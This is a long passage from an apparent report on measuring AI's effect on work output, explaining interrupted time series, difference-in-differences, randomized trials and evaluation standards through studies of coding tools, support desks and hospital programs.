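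### Fitting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series makes fuller use of the earlier record. It fits the trend before adoption, extends that trend forward as the counterfactual, and tests whether the later figures depart from it. The usual regression is

Yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃Dₜ(t − T) + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the outcome in month t, T is the first month with the AI system, and Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficients are:

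- b₀, the level at the start of the series
- b₁, the change per month before adoption
- b₂, the jump at adoption
- b₃, the change in slope after adoption

The last term, eₜ, is whatever variation the line doesn't fit. The estimated effect k months after adoption is b₂ + b₃k.

For the help desk that closed 100, 110, 120 and 130 tickets and then 135 and 140 with an AI system, b₀ is 100, b₁ is 10, and b₂ and b₃ are both −5. The effect is −5 tickets in the first month with AI and −10 in the second, which averages to the −7.5 calculated earlier.

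In this design, b₁ accounts for steady improvement that began before the AI system arrived. A long record also makes a single unusual month easy to spot, and b₃ helps distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-time gain. If a team clears its backlog and then returns to normal, the jump will be positive and the change in slope negative.

Six months of data is far too little for a real analysis. A straight-line projection becomes less reliable with each month it is extended, and growth often isn't linear. Neighboring months also tend to share the same disturbances, and Campbell and Ross warn that the usual statistical tests then produce too many significant results. Even with that bias, the simple tests showed no significant change in Connecticut's deaths.

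Two other precautions from the Connecticut case apply to AI. The first is to take the date of the change from outside the data, because someone who finds a break in the series and then looks for a tool that arrived that month will nearly always find one. The second is to confirm that the change took place. License suspensions for speeding rose from 231 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, so Connecticut had clearly done what it announced. For an AI system, a usage log can provide this check, since people may ignore software that their employer has bought.

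An interrupted time series can't separate the AI system from anything else that changed in the same month. Suppose the company also reorganized its teams in month T. The regression needs another term, cRₜ, where Rₜ is 1 after the reorganization. But Rₜ then equals Dₜ in every month, so

b₂Dₜ + cRₜ = (b₂ + c)Dₜ

When a team is reorganized at the same time as it gets an AI system, its figures determine only the sum of the two effects. Ten more years of figures from that team wouldn't separate them. That would require a team that went through the same reorganization without getting the AI system, or that went through the two changes at different times.

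### Subtracting the change elsewhere

A team like that provides a comparison group. Difference-in-differences takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period. In this invented example, the figures are merged code changes per team per month:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Teams without AI | 40 | 52 | +12 |
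| Difference | 10 | 28 | +18 |

A before-and-after comparison gives 30 extra changes a month for the teams with AI. The teams without AI gained 12, so the estimated uplift is 18. The two groups don't need to start at the same level, because the method compares only how much each group's output rose or fell.

It does need the *parallel trends* assumption, which is that the adopters would have gained the same amount as the comparison group if they hadn't had the AI system. The assumption depends on the scale. The teams without AI grew by 12 changes, but also by 30%. If the other teams would have grown by 30% too, they would have reached 65, and the uplift is 15. Both versions can't be right, since the groups started at different levels. Studies of output often choose the percentage version and use logarithms:

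ln(80/50) − ln(52/40) ≈ 0.21

The result is in *log points*. Raising e to that power converts it to a ratio of e^0.21 ≈ 1.23, or 23% more output than without AI.

An analyst can check whether the groups' trends were parallel before adoption, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. If the gap between the groups was about 10 in each of the previous 12 months, the assumption is more believable. If the gap grew from 4 to 10 over those months, the adopters were already pulling ahead and the estimate is probably too high. Checking earlier months can't reveal a difference that starts in the adoption month itself, for example if a manager brings in an AI system and two contractors in the same week.

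In Connecticut, the longer record had weakened the governor's claim, but comparison with nearby states partly strengthened it again. Deaths per person fell in 1956 in all four of the nearby states that Campbell and Ross examined, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's, which seems to be strong evidence against the claim. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept dropping, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states as a group widened steadily. Regression to the mean can explain one fall after a record year, but it doesn't plausibly explain three more years of relative improvement. The most favorable statistical test was borderline, with a one-tailed p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross conclude that the crackdown may have worked, but that the evidence isn't unequivocal proof.

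### Hospitals that improved anyway

Hospital safety programs are some of the clearest examples of what happens when evaluators add a comparison group. In the 2000s, the Keystone project reported a large fall in bloodstream infections from catheters in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan. England's National Health Service tried to repeat it with Matching Michigan, a program that ran in over 200 units from April 2009 to March 2011. The reported rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use in the first units to join to 1.48 across the program, which was almost exactly the rate Michigan had reached.

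The units joined in four groups, one after another, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections were falling as fast in the waiting units as in those already taking part. Infections that patients had picked up elsewhere in the hospital, which the program didn't target, were falling at the same rate. A software company could use the second check by tracking a kind of work for which nobody uses its AI system.

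The general improvement probably had several causes. The government had been promoting the same infection-control procedures since 2007. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating units and found that one had transformed its practices because of the program, five had stepped up existing efforts and 11 had changed little. Some waiting units may also have copied the program before they joined, which would make its true effect larger than the comparison suggests.

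Keystone's own results came from a similar before-and-after comparison, and later controlled studies, including a randomized trial outside Michigan, suggested that its effect was probably real. So a large fall in infections was decent evidence for the program in one place and poor evidence in the other, and no one could have told the two cases apart from the infection rates alone.

The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011) describes another program, which aimed to improve safety across whole hospitals. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (2011) compared nine English hospitals in the program's second phase with nine others matched to them. Use of a recommended pneumonia severity score rose from 2.0% to 41.7% of sampled patients in the program's hospitals. From those figures alone, the program could have claimed a twentyfold improvement, but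 use also rose elevenfold in the comparison hospitals, from 1.9% to 21.4%. The program's hospitals gained about 20 percentage points more, but with only 50 to 60 patients in each sample, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of soap and hand rub rose sharply in both groups, and infections with two dangerous bacteria fell sharply in both.

Comparison groups can also mislead. Deaths among the medical patients sampled fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in the program's hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in the others. By difference-in-differences, the program's estimated effect was a statistically significant drop of 8.3 percentage points. But reviewers judged that fewer than 8% of the deaths were avoidable, so better care can't account for a gap that large. The two groups had very different death rates at the start, and their patients probably differed in ways that the matching didn't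 adjust for.

In *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) call the general improvement a "rising tide". They observe that evaluations often take place when awareness of the problem is already high, so hospitals outside the program are working on it too. Companies are adopting AI under similar conditions. A software maker that buys an AI bug finder because it fears AI-assisted attacks will probably also hire security staff and review old reports, and competitors that don't buy one will probably do the same.

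### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

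The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. The 246 developers who were active throughout raised their output 2.3-fold, so new hires don't explain the rise.

To find out how much AI contributed, He and colleagues analyzed the 564 developers with at least three active months. Of these, 451 used one of two AI coding tools, Cursor or Claude Code, and 113 used neither. Some had started with Cursor before the target existed, but most started with Claude Code afterward. The researchers took each person's starting date from the tools' logs and counted the pull requests each developer opened per month. Counting only those that the company merged barely changes the result.

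Because people started at different times, the researchers could compare each adopter's change with that of colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. This *staggered* version of difference-in-differences can underestimate AI's effect when the effect grows over time. Suppose AI adds 10 pull requests to Ana's output in her first month and 30 in her second. Ben starts a month after her and also gains 10. Using Ana as the comparison for Ben means subtracting her gain of 20 that month from his gain of 10, which wrongly implies that AI reduced his output by 10. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, measured this problem with 5,000 simulated software teams whose true uplift was known, and found that the standard regression underestimated the uplift by 8% to 16%.

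Two newer methods, one by Callaway and Sant'Anna and one by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, avoid the trap by using only people who haven't yet adopted as the comparison. Here are the estimates of the average effect of adoption from the standard regression and from these methods:

| Method | Log points | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one adjustment for the whole period after the target | +0.354 | 42% |
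| Standard, with a separate adjustment for each month | +0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | +0.162 | 18% |
| Borusyak–Jaravel–Spiess | +0.132 | 14% |

The range of +0.13 to +0.35 log points is an increase of 14% to 42%. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate isn't statistically significant, and the lowest estimate is significant only at the 10% level. All four estimates are far below the doubling that the company could truthfully have announced.

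However, these averages combine people's first month with later ones, and the gain grew over time. Without the separate monthly adjustments, the estimated effect was 1.51-fold three months after adoption, 1.55-fold after six and 1.99-fold after nine. He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46-fold for the level of AI use in April 2026. It combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a larger gain that grows with accumulated use. If this estimate is right, everything else at the company multiplied output by about 1.43 (2.09 / 1.46), nearly as much as AI did. The gain from accumulated use is less certain than the jump at adoption, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so high output could cause heavy use as well as result from it.

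The two newer methods give lower figures mainly because output rose steeply in early 2026 even among developers who hadn't adopted, and the methods assume this shared rise would have happened anyway. Some of the rise probably came from AI use that wasn't counted as adoption. Of the 113 developers classed as never-adopters, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-authored. When He and colleagues also counted those labels as adoption, their highest estimate rose from 0.354 to 0.410. The bottom of the range is therefore probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

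### Pressure, padding and real work

The never-adopters are a useful comparison group because they faced the same target. If the email had led everyone to split their work into smaller pieces, the never-adopters' counts would have risen too, and the method would have subtracted that rise. Output changed by only about 10% at the date of the target, and the larger gains came after each person adopted AI. The comparison can't rule out that the most eager people adopted AI and began gaming the metric in the same month.

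He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were just splitting the same work into more pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting would have made it shorter. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about 15 days a month instead of 14, and the extra days account for at most a fifth of the total gain. On the whole, this is good evidence that developers weren't just splitting up the same work.

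It is weaker evidence about how much useful work they added. AI-written code can be wordy, so longer pull requests don't necessarily do more. With the separate monthly adjustments, adoption raised the number of pull requests by about 15% in this part of the analysis, but it raised the number of changed lines by only 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The classification of pull requests as bug fixes or features also relies mostly on their titles, which AI systems write differently from people.

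The gain was also uneven. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The average result may therefore not apply to a company with mostly old code. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

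### What happened to review

By April 2026 the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

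In early 2025, a merged pull request had usually passed a human check. By April 2026, nearly a third were merged without one. The headline figure counts merged pull requests throughout, but its meaning changed because the company changed what they had to go through before merging.

The available signs of quality didn't get worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, remained a small share of all pull requests, and that share fell slightly. After an AI-authored pull request, the person who submitted it was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount. That pattern fits people being busier in general and doesn't suggest they were mostly repairing AI's mistakes.

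These measures would show a sudden collapse but not slower damage. The records contain no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and if reviewers look less closely, they may also miss more changes that need reverting. Effects on failures are also harder to detect than effects on output. In Alenezi's simulation, a study needed about 50 teams to detect AI's effect on release stability, and about 400 to detect whether stronger teams suffered less.

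AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size from the same developer and month. This is a correlation, and it may reflect developers giving AI harder jobs. A company that counts only merges would miss this delay.

### A support desk and open-source projects

The company in that study let developers decide when to start. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines a rollout in which the employer largely controlled access. It covers 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could use or ignore them. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average.

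Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months of experience who didn't. Gaining experience is a form of maturation, so in a before-and-after comparison of new hires, everything they learned in their first six months would have looked like an effect of the assistant. The staggered rollout made it possible to separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of experience.

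The result is a more convincing measure of useful output than most, because a resolved issue is closer to what the employer wants than a pull request is. But the assistant was an early one, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of what a current model would do in the same workplace.

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the staggered design to open-source software, comparing about 800 projects that adopted Cursor with about 1,400 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. There were lasting increases of about 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and about 41% in a standard measure of the code's complexity. The researchers found that the added complexity helped cause the later slowdown.

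A project could have reported a fourfold increase after its first month with Cursor, but a year later it would have had messier code and no extra speed. At the company with the doubling target, gains were modest in the first month and large later. A short window can therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect. The tools and settings differed too much to say which pattern is typical, though the company's developers had newer models, unlimited budgets and colleagues whose job was to maintain the code.

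Timing may also explain part of the first-month jump in the open-source projects. The researchers dated adoption from Cursor configuration files in a project's code, and people may add such a file just as they begin a burst of work. Matching projects on past activity can't correct for a burst that would have started anyway.

### Early adopters, colleagues and changing models

Early adopters are unusual, with or without a burst. At the company with the target, they opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI. Comparing each person with their own past removes a stable difference like that, but it doesn't show that the remaining developers would gain as much. As with Opower's first utilities, those with the most to gain may have adopted first, so the average gain among adopters could overstate what a company would get by requiring everyone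 to use AI.

People also choose how heavily to use AI. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who produced about 40% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest AI use. Engineers have reason to use AI more in weeks when they have a lot of code to write, so some of the 40% increase would have happened without AI.

An AI system may also affect colleagues who don't use it, which makes them a poor comparison group. Suppose ten developers adopt AI and each completes 10 more tasks a month, while ten others each complete 4 fewer because they now spend more time reviewing. Difference-in-differences gives an uplift of 14 tasks per adopter, or 140 in total, but the company has gained only 60. If the non-adopters instead benefit, perhaps because automated review gets their own work merged sooner, the method understates the gain. Campbell and Ross recognized the same problem in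 comparing Connecticut with neighboring states, where drivers who crossed the state line might also have slowed down. Comparing whole teams or companies that seldom work together reduces the problem, but it leaves fewer units to compare, and they differ more from one another.

Finally, the AI system changes during a long study. Several Claude models came out during the months that He and colleagues studied, and the logs don't record which one a developer used. Someone who started in July 2025 reached the ninth month in April 2026 with much more practice and a much better model, so the near doubling at nine months reflects both. The researchers tried to estimate the separate effects of three releases, the earliest in September 2025. They also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the three real ones. AI use was climbing so steeply across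 the company that almost any date in those months would have appeared to have a large effect.

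## Randomized trials and controlled tests

In the comparisons with colleagues and other companies, somebody usually chose who got the AI system and when, and that choice may have depended on how much the recipients would gain. A randomized trial assigns access by chance. Controlled capability tests also remove outside influences, but they measure what an AI system can do, not what people gain from having it.

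### What random assignment adds

Suppose a developer has 200 tasks, and a computer randomly picks 100 of them to be done with an AI system. Difficult tasks are equally likely to end up in either group, and so are tasks that fall in the week of a reorganization or differ in ways nobody has thought to measure. The average time for the 100 tasks done without AI is therefore a fair estimate of how long the other 100 would have taken without it, over the same months.

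Even with random assignment, one group may by chance contain more hard tasks. The confidence interval shows how large the resulting error could plausibly be. Random assignment also doesn't fix a poor outcome measure or account for the absence of people who refused to take part.

### The early-2025 slowdown

METR, the nonprofit that later estimated Anthropic's research speed, ran a trial like this between February and June 2025. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes 16 experienced open-source developers who did 246 real tasks in their own mature projects. The developers chose the tasks, mostly an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterward, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

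The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the developers' mistake is still relevant to self-reported figures. They had done similar tasks with and without AI, in code they knew well, and got the direction of the effect wrong. People who answer a company survey usually have no recent work without AI to compare with.

However, self-reports aren't always too high. In an earlier trial by GitHub's own researchers, 95 developers built a small web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished about 56% faster, while participants had guessed about 35%. Applying a standard discount to every survey would therefore be a mistake. If Anthropic's staff, who estimated a fourfold gain, made the same proportional error as METR's developers, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold (4 × 0.84 / 1.25). If they erred like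 the GitHub participants, it would be more than fourfold.

### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
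| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they didn't trust these results. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main reason was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

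METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the people who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. In total, it saves 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial can only measure a saving of 5%. That is correct for the tasks in the trial, but it is a quarter of what AI saves in the developer's normal work. Random assignment can't prevent this error, because the developer removes the tasks before assignment.

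Two other problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once METR had assigned it to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly gave up on long tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another. A developer who recorded an hour for the first task, but spent 40 minutes of that hour on the second, would make work with AI look three times as slow as it was.

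The benefit was therefore probably larger than the raw figures suggest, but it is hard to say by how much. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, who may still have submitted most of their tasks to the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD also estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the best cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large speed-up, but the estimate would have been higher still if the missing work included tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

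METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the trial as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, given the direction of the biases, but the data alone don't establish it because both of the later intervals include zero.

### METR's later measurements

METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder, because some participants would have to give up AI entirely.

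Surveys avoid this problem. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more *value* they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, during the trial in which METR's developers were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial gives a reason to doubt what the respondents remembered.

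METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone had AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

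This design solves several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can hold back a task, and the clock runs only while a person is actively working. But the 1.8 is the uplift of one model over another, so it doesn't show how much either model helps over no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical score, which may suit AI better than most research does.

### Trials inside companies

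In the largest workplace trials of coding assistants, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Cui and colleagues randomly gave some developers access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as people typed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports a pooled result of 26% more completed tasks across 4,867 developers. Less experienced developers gained more. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain.

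In a separate analysis of two of the companies, developers with access completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Cui and colleagues warn that these estimates are imprecise, partly because many people didn't use the tool they had received.

Low use matters because a trial randomizes access. If everyone who uses AI gains equally, then

effect of access = (share using AI in the access group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of use

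Suppose AI raises a user's output by 30%, but only 60% of the people with access use it, and 20% of the control group use it anyway. The measured effect of access is (0.6 − 0.2) × 30% = 12%. That figure may be useful to a company deciding whether to buy licenses, but it understates how much AI helps the people who use it.

These trials tested an early assistant. In May 2026 METR noted that, apart from its own trials, most relevant experiments had used data from 2024 or earlier. Newer workplace studies are larger, but most are not randomized. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company began offering them the coding agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The paper estimates that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without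 these agents.

Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use the agents. The busiest engineers had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created no pull requests beforehand, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would be biased. The engineers had already had access to other versions of Copilot for years. The 24% is therefore the uplift of agents over older AI tools, and the gain over no AI could be larger.

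### Guidelines for trials of AI

Many standards for randomized trials come from medicine, where the treatment usually stays the same and patients in the control group can't easily get it elsewhere. AI differs in both respects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 recommendations, several of which address problems that are unusually severe with AI.

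People in the control group may use AI without permission, since free chatbots are easy to access. As the formula above shows, this shrinks the measured effect even if the AI system works just as well. The guidelines recommend recording actual use through activity logs or similar methods. The main analysis should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them. A second analysis can estimate the effect on those who followed the rules.

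One person's AI use can also affect colleagues in the control group, as it can in difference-in-differences. Assigning whole teams reduces this spillover, but it requires more people, because members of a team tend to resemble one another. For teams of m people, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people.

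Model updates are as much a problem for long trials as for other long studies. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version where possible and recording any updates. But if the version is fixed for a long trial, hardly anyone may still be using it by the time the results come out.

The recommended sample sizes are also large. The guidelines set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims, and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a simple trial needs roughly

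2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 296 people per group

or about 560 per group in the teams above. Few companies will do this for each new model. METR's trials could be much smaller because each developer did tasks with and without AI, so stable differences between people mattered less. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set of guidelines produces better studies, as its developers acknowledge, but the three problems above are real with or without that evidence.

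### Controlled capability tests

A capability test often needs no human participants. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that models had successfully attacked a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. The network had no active defenders, and the models started with extra access.

This is strong evidence that the models can carry out such an attack. It doesn't show how often they would succeed against a real company, where they would start without the extra access and defenders might notice them early.

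The test also doesn't measure uplift to attackers, which depends on what they could do without AI. A professional team that could already break into such a network might save time and money, while a person with no hacking skills might gain the ability to carry out the whole attack.

A test can show more of a model's ability than a deployment does, because it removes obstacles unrelated to that ability. While curl was refusing reports in July, a test on its code would have shown that the tools still worked. A company may also forbid risky actions or have too few people to check the model's output.

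A deployment can show more than a test for other reasons. At Mozilla, engineers spent weeks improving the harness, and the model then searched real code for flaws nobody knew about, so no test could have listed them as correct answers. Also, once two models succeed in every run of a test, it can't show which is better.

People can also compensate for a model's weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The same models could still make those employees much faster, because an employee can give the model the parts it does well and correct the rest.

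### How the coding evidence fits together

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) helps explain why results on coding differ so much. It applies difference-in-differences to records from 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, pull requests by 23% and commits by 20%. But the number of finished work items, such as completed features or fixes, rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

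All of these measures covered the same companies, months and tools, so the choice of outcome alone can more than halve the apparent benefit.

The other study used an interruption that developers didn't choose. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Fable 5 scored about 11 percentage points higher on a coding benchmark, but access to it raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3.

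This seems to conflict with METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 made people 1.8 times as fast as an older Opus model. Much of the conflict probably comes from the outcome measured here, the share of pull requests merged within a week. Fable 5's future users were already merging 92.7% of theirs within a week before its release, so the share couldn't have risen by more than 7.3 points, while METR's task had no such ceiling. In a sample of the pull requests, the people who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model could save its user hours without changing the share merged within a week.

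The number of merged pull requests is a better measure, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for it during the suspension. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). This is good evidence that a typical upgrade doesn't immediately produce a large jump in merged pull requests. But it covers only the first week, and developers may use a better model to do harder work rather than to merge more pull requests.

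The next table puts the main results on a common scale, where 1 means no change. For METR's trials, it assumes that people who finish tasks faster use the saved time to do more tasks.

| Evidence | Period | Compared with | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues' trials | 2024 or earlier | No Copilot | 1.26 |
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | No AI | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial | Late 2025 | No AI | 1.22 returning, 1.04 new |
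| Chen and Stratton, agents | To March 2026 | Companies without agents | 1.23 pull requests, at most 1.12 finished items |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early 2026 | Older AI tools | 1.24 |
| Company that aimed to double output | To April 2026 | Colleagues yet to adopt | 1.14 to 1.42 |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | November 2026 | Older model | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's code count | Spring 2026 | Its own output in 2024 | 8 |

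Most of the workplace studies with a control or comparison group found average increases in coding output of about 10% to 40%. None of these averages is close to a doubling. The agreement between the studies is partly a coincidence, because they tested tools ranging from early Copilot to Claude Code, and some compared them with no AI while others compared them with older AI.

METR's first trial is the clearest exception. Its developers were experienced and knew their code well, and such developers gained least in Cui and colleagues' trials. AI also helped less in older code at the company that aimed to double its output. The trial's date also matters, because for the developers who returned, AI went from increasing task time by 19% to reducing it by 18%. That is a 1.45-fold improvement in its effect on speed within about a year, though the small sample and withheld tasks make the number very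 rough.

Anthropic's and Microsoft's figures both cover the first half of 2026, and engineers at both companies used Claude Code, so dates can't explain why Anthropic's figure is so much higher. Differences in measurement explain at least part of the gap. Microsoft's researchers counted pull requests and estimated the gain over older AI tools. Anthropic counted lines of code and compared them with 2024, so its figure includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. At the company with the doubling target, comparing adopters with colleagues removed most of the apparent gain.

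Some of the gap is probably real. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview when most other companies didn't, and many of them are unusually skilled at working with AI. The published studies can't separate that advantage from the effects of measurement, because they differ in outcomes, people and models. Inconsistent outcome measures are common in this field. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, while a typical study used only about five.

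## What a credible field report would contain

Studies of AI at work would be easier to reconcile if they all reported the same things. Evaluators in government, education and medicine have long had rules for what a report on a program must contain before anyone should rely on it. Most of these rules apply to AI with little change.

### Standards from other fields

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) is the UK government's central guide to evaluating its own policies. It covers the familiar designs, from randomized trials to interrupted time series. It also has rules on conduct, which most published figures on AI don't follow:

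- Evaluators should publish their plan before they collect data, so that the results can't influence the design.
- They should calculate beforehand how small an effect the study could detect.
- They should keep an audit trail of every change to the evaluation.
- Departments should publish the findings whatever they are, within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version.

The last rule is aimed directly at publication selection, because a department that follows it can't quietly drop a disappointing result.

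The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, supplements the *Magenta Book*. Because AI is software, an organization can usually control who gets it and when, so evaluators can randomize access, the date of access, or encouragement such as training. Before the rollout, they should describe business as usual in detail, since they may not be able to reconstruct it afterward. They should also name the model and describe how people used it. When an organization introduces AI together with other changes, the UK government suggests contribution analysis. Evaluators set out the steps by which the AI system should have produced the result, then look for evidence of each step and of rival explanations. Tracing Firefox's April fixes to their sources is an informal version of contribution analysis. It can show that AI contributed, but it doesn't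 give a precise estimate of how much.

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that rates education research, has strict rules about comparison groups in version 3.0 of its standards. A randomized trial that loses many participants must show that the remaining groups were similar at the start, and even then it can only meet the standards "with reservations". The unfinished tasks in METR's second trial are losses of this kind. For non-randomized studies, the standards exclude any comparison in which the groups initially differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations. At the company that aimed to double its output, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations ahead of their colleagues before they used AI. That study shouldn't be rejected outright, because it compares each developer's change and not just the two groups' levels. But such a large gap gives good reason to doubt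 that the groups would have followed parallel trends without AI.

Health researchers have two other tools that suit field reports. With ROBINS-I, a method for judging non-randomized studies, reviewers first describe the randomized trial that the study is meant to imitate. They then rate the risk of bias in seven areas, such as confounding, missing data and selective reporting. The overall rating can't be better than the worst of the seven. SQUIRE is a checklist for reports of improvement work in health care. Authors who follow it describe the setting, how the intervention changed, and any unexpected costs or problems.

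Wilder and Zhou apply similar ideas directly to AI. They treat a before-and-after report as an *event study*, the economists' term for a design that tracks an outcome before and after an event. At a minimum, they want the report to include the trend before deployment and any change in the population it measures. For vulnerability finding, the second requirement would include reporting which parts of the code the company searched in each period. They also ask researchers to label pilots as pilots. A team running a pilot adjusts the system as it goes, which is sensible during development but usually makes the system's effect hard to measure well.
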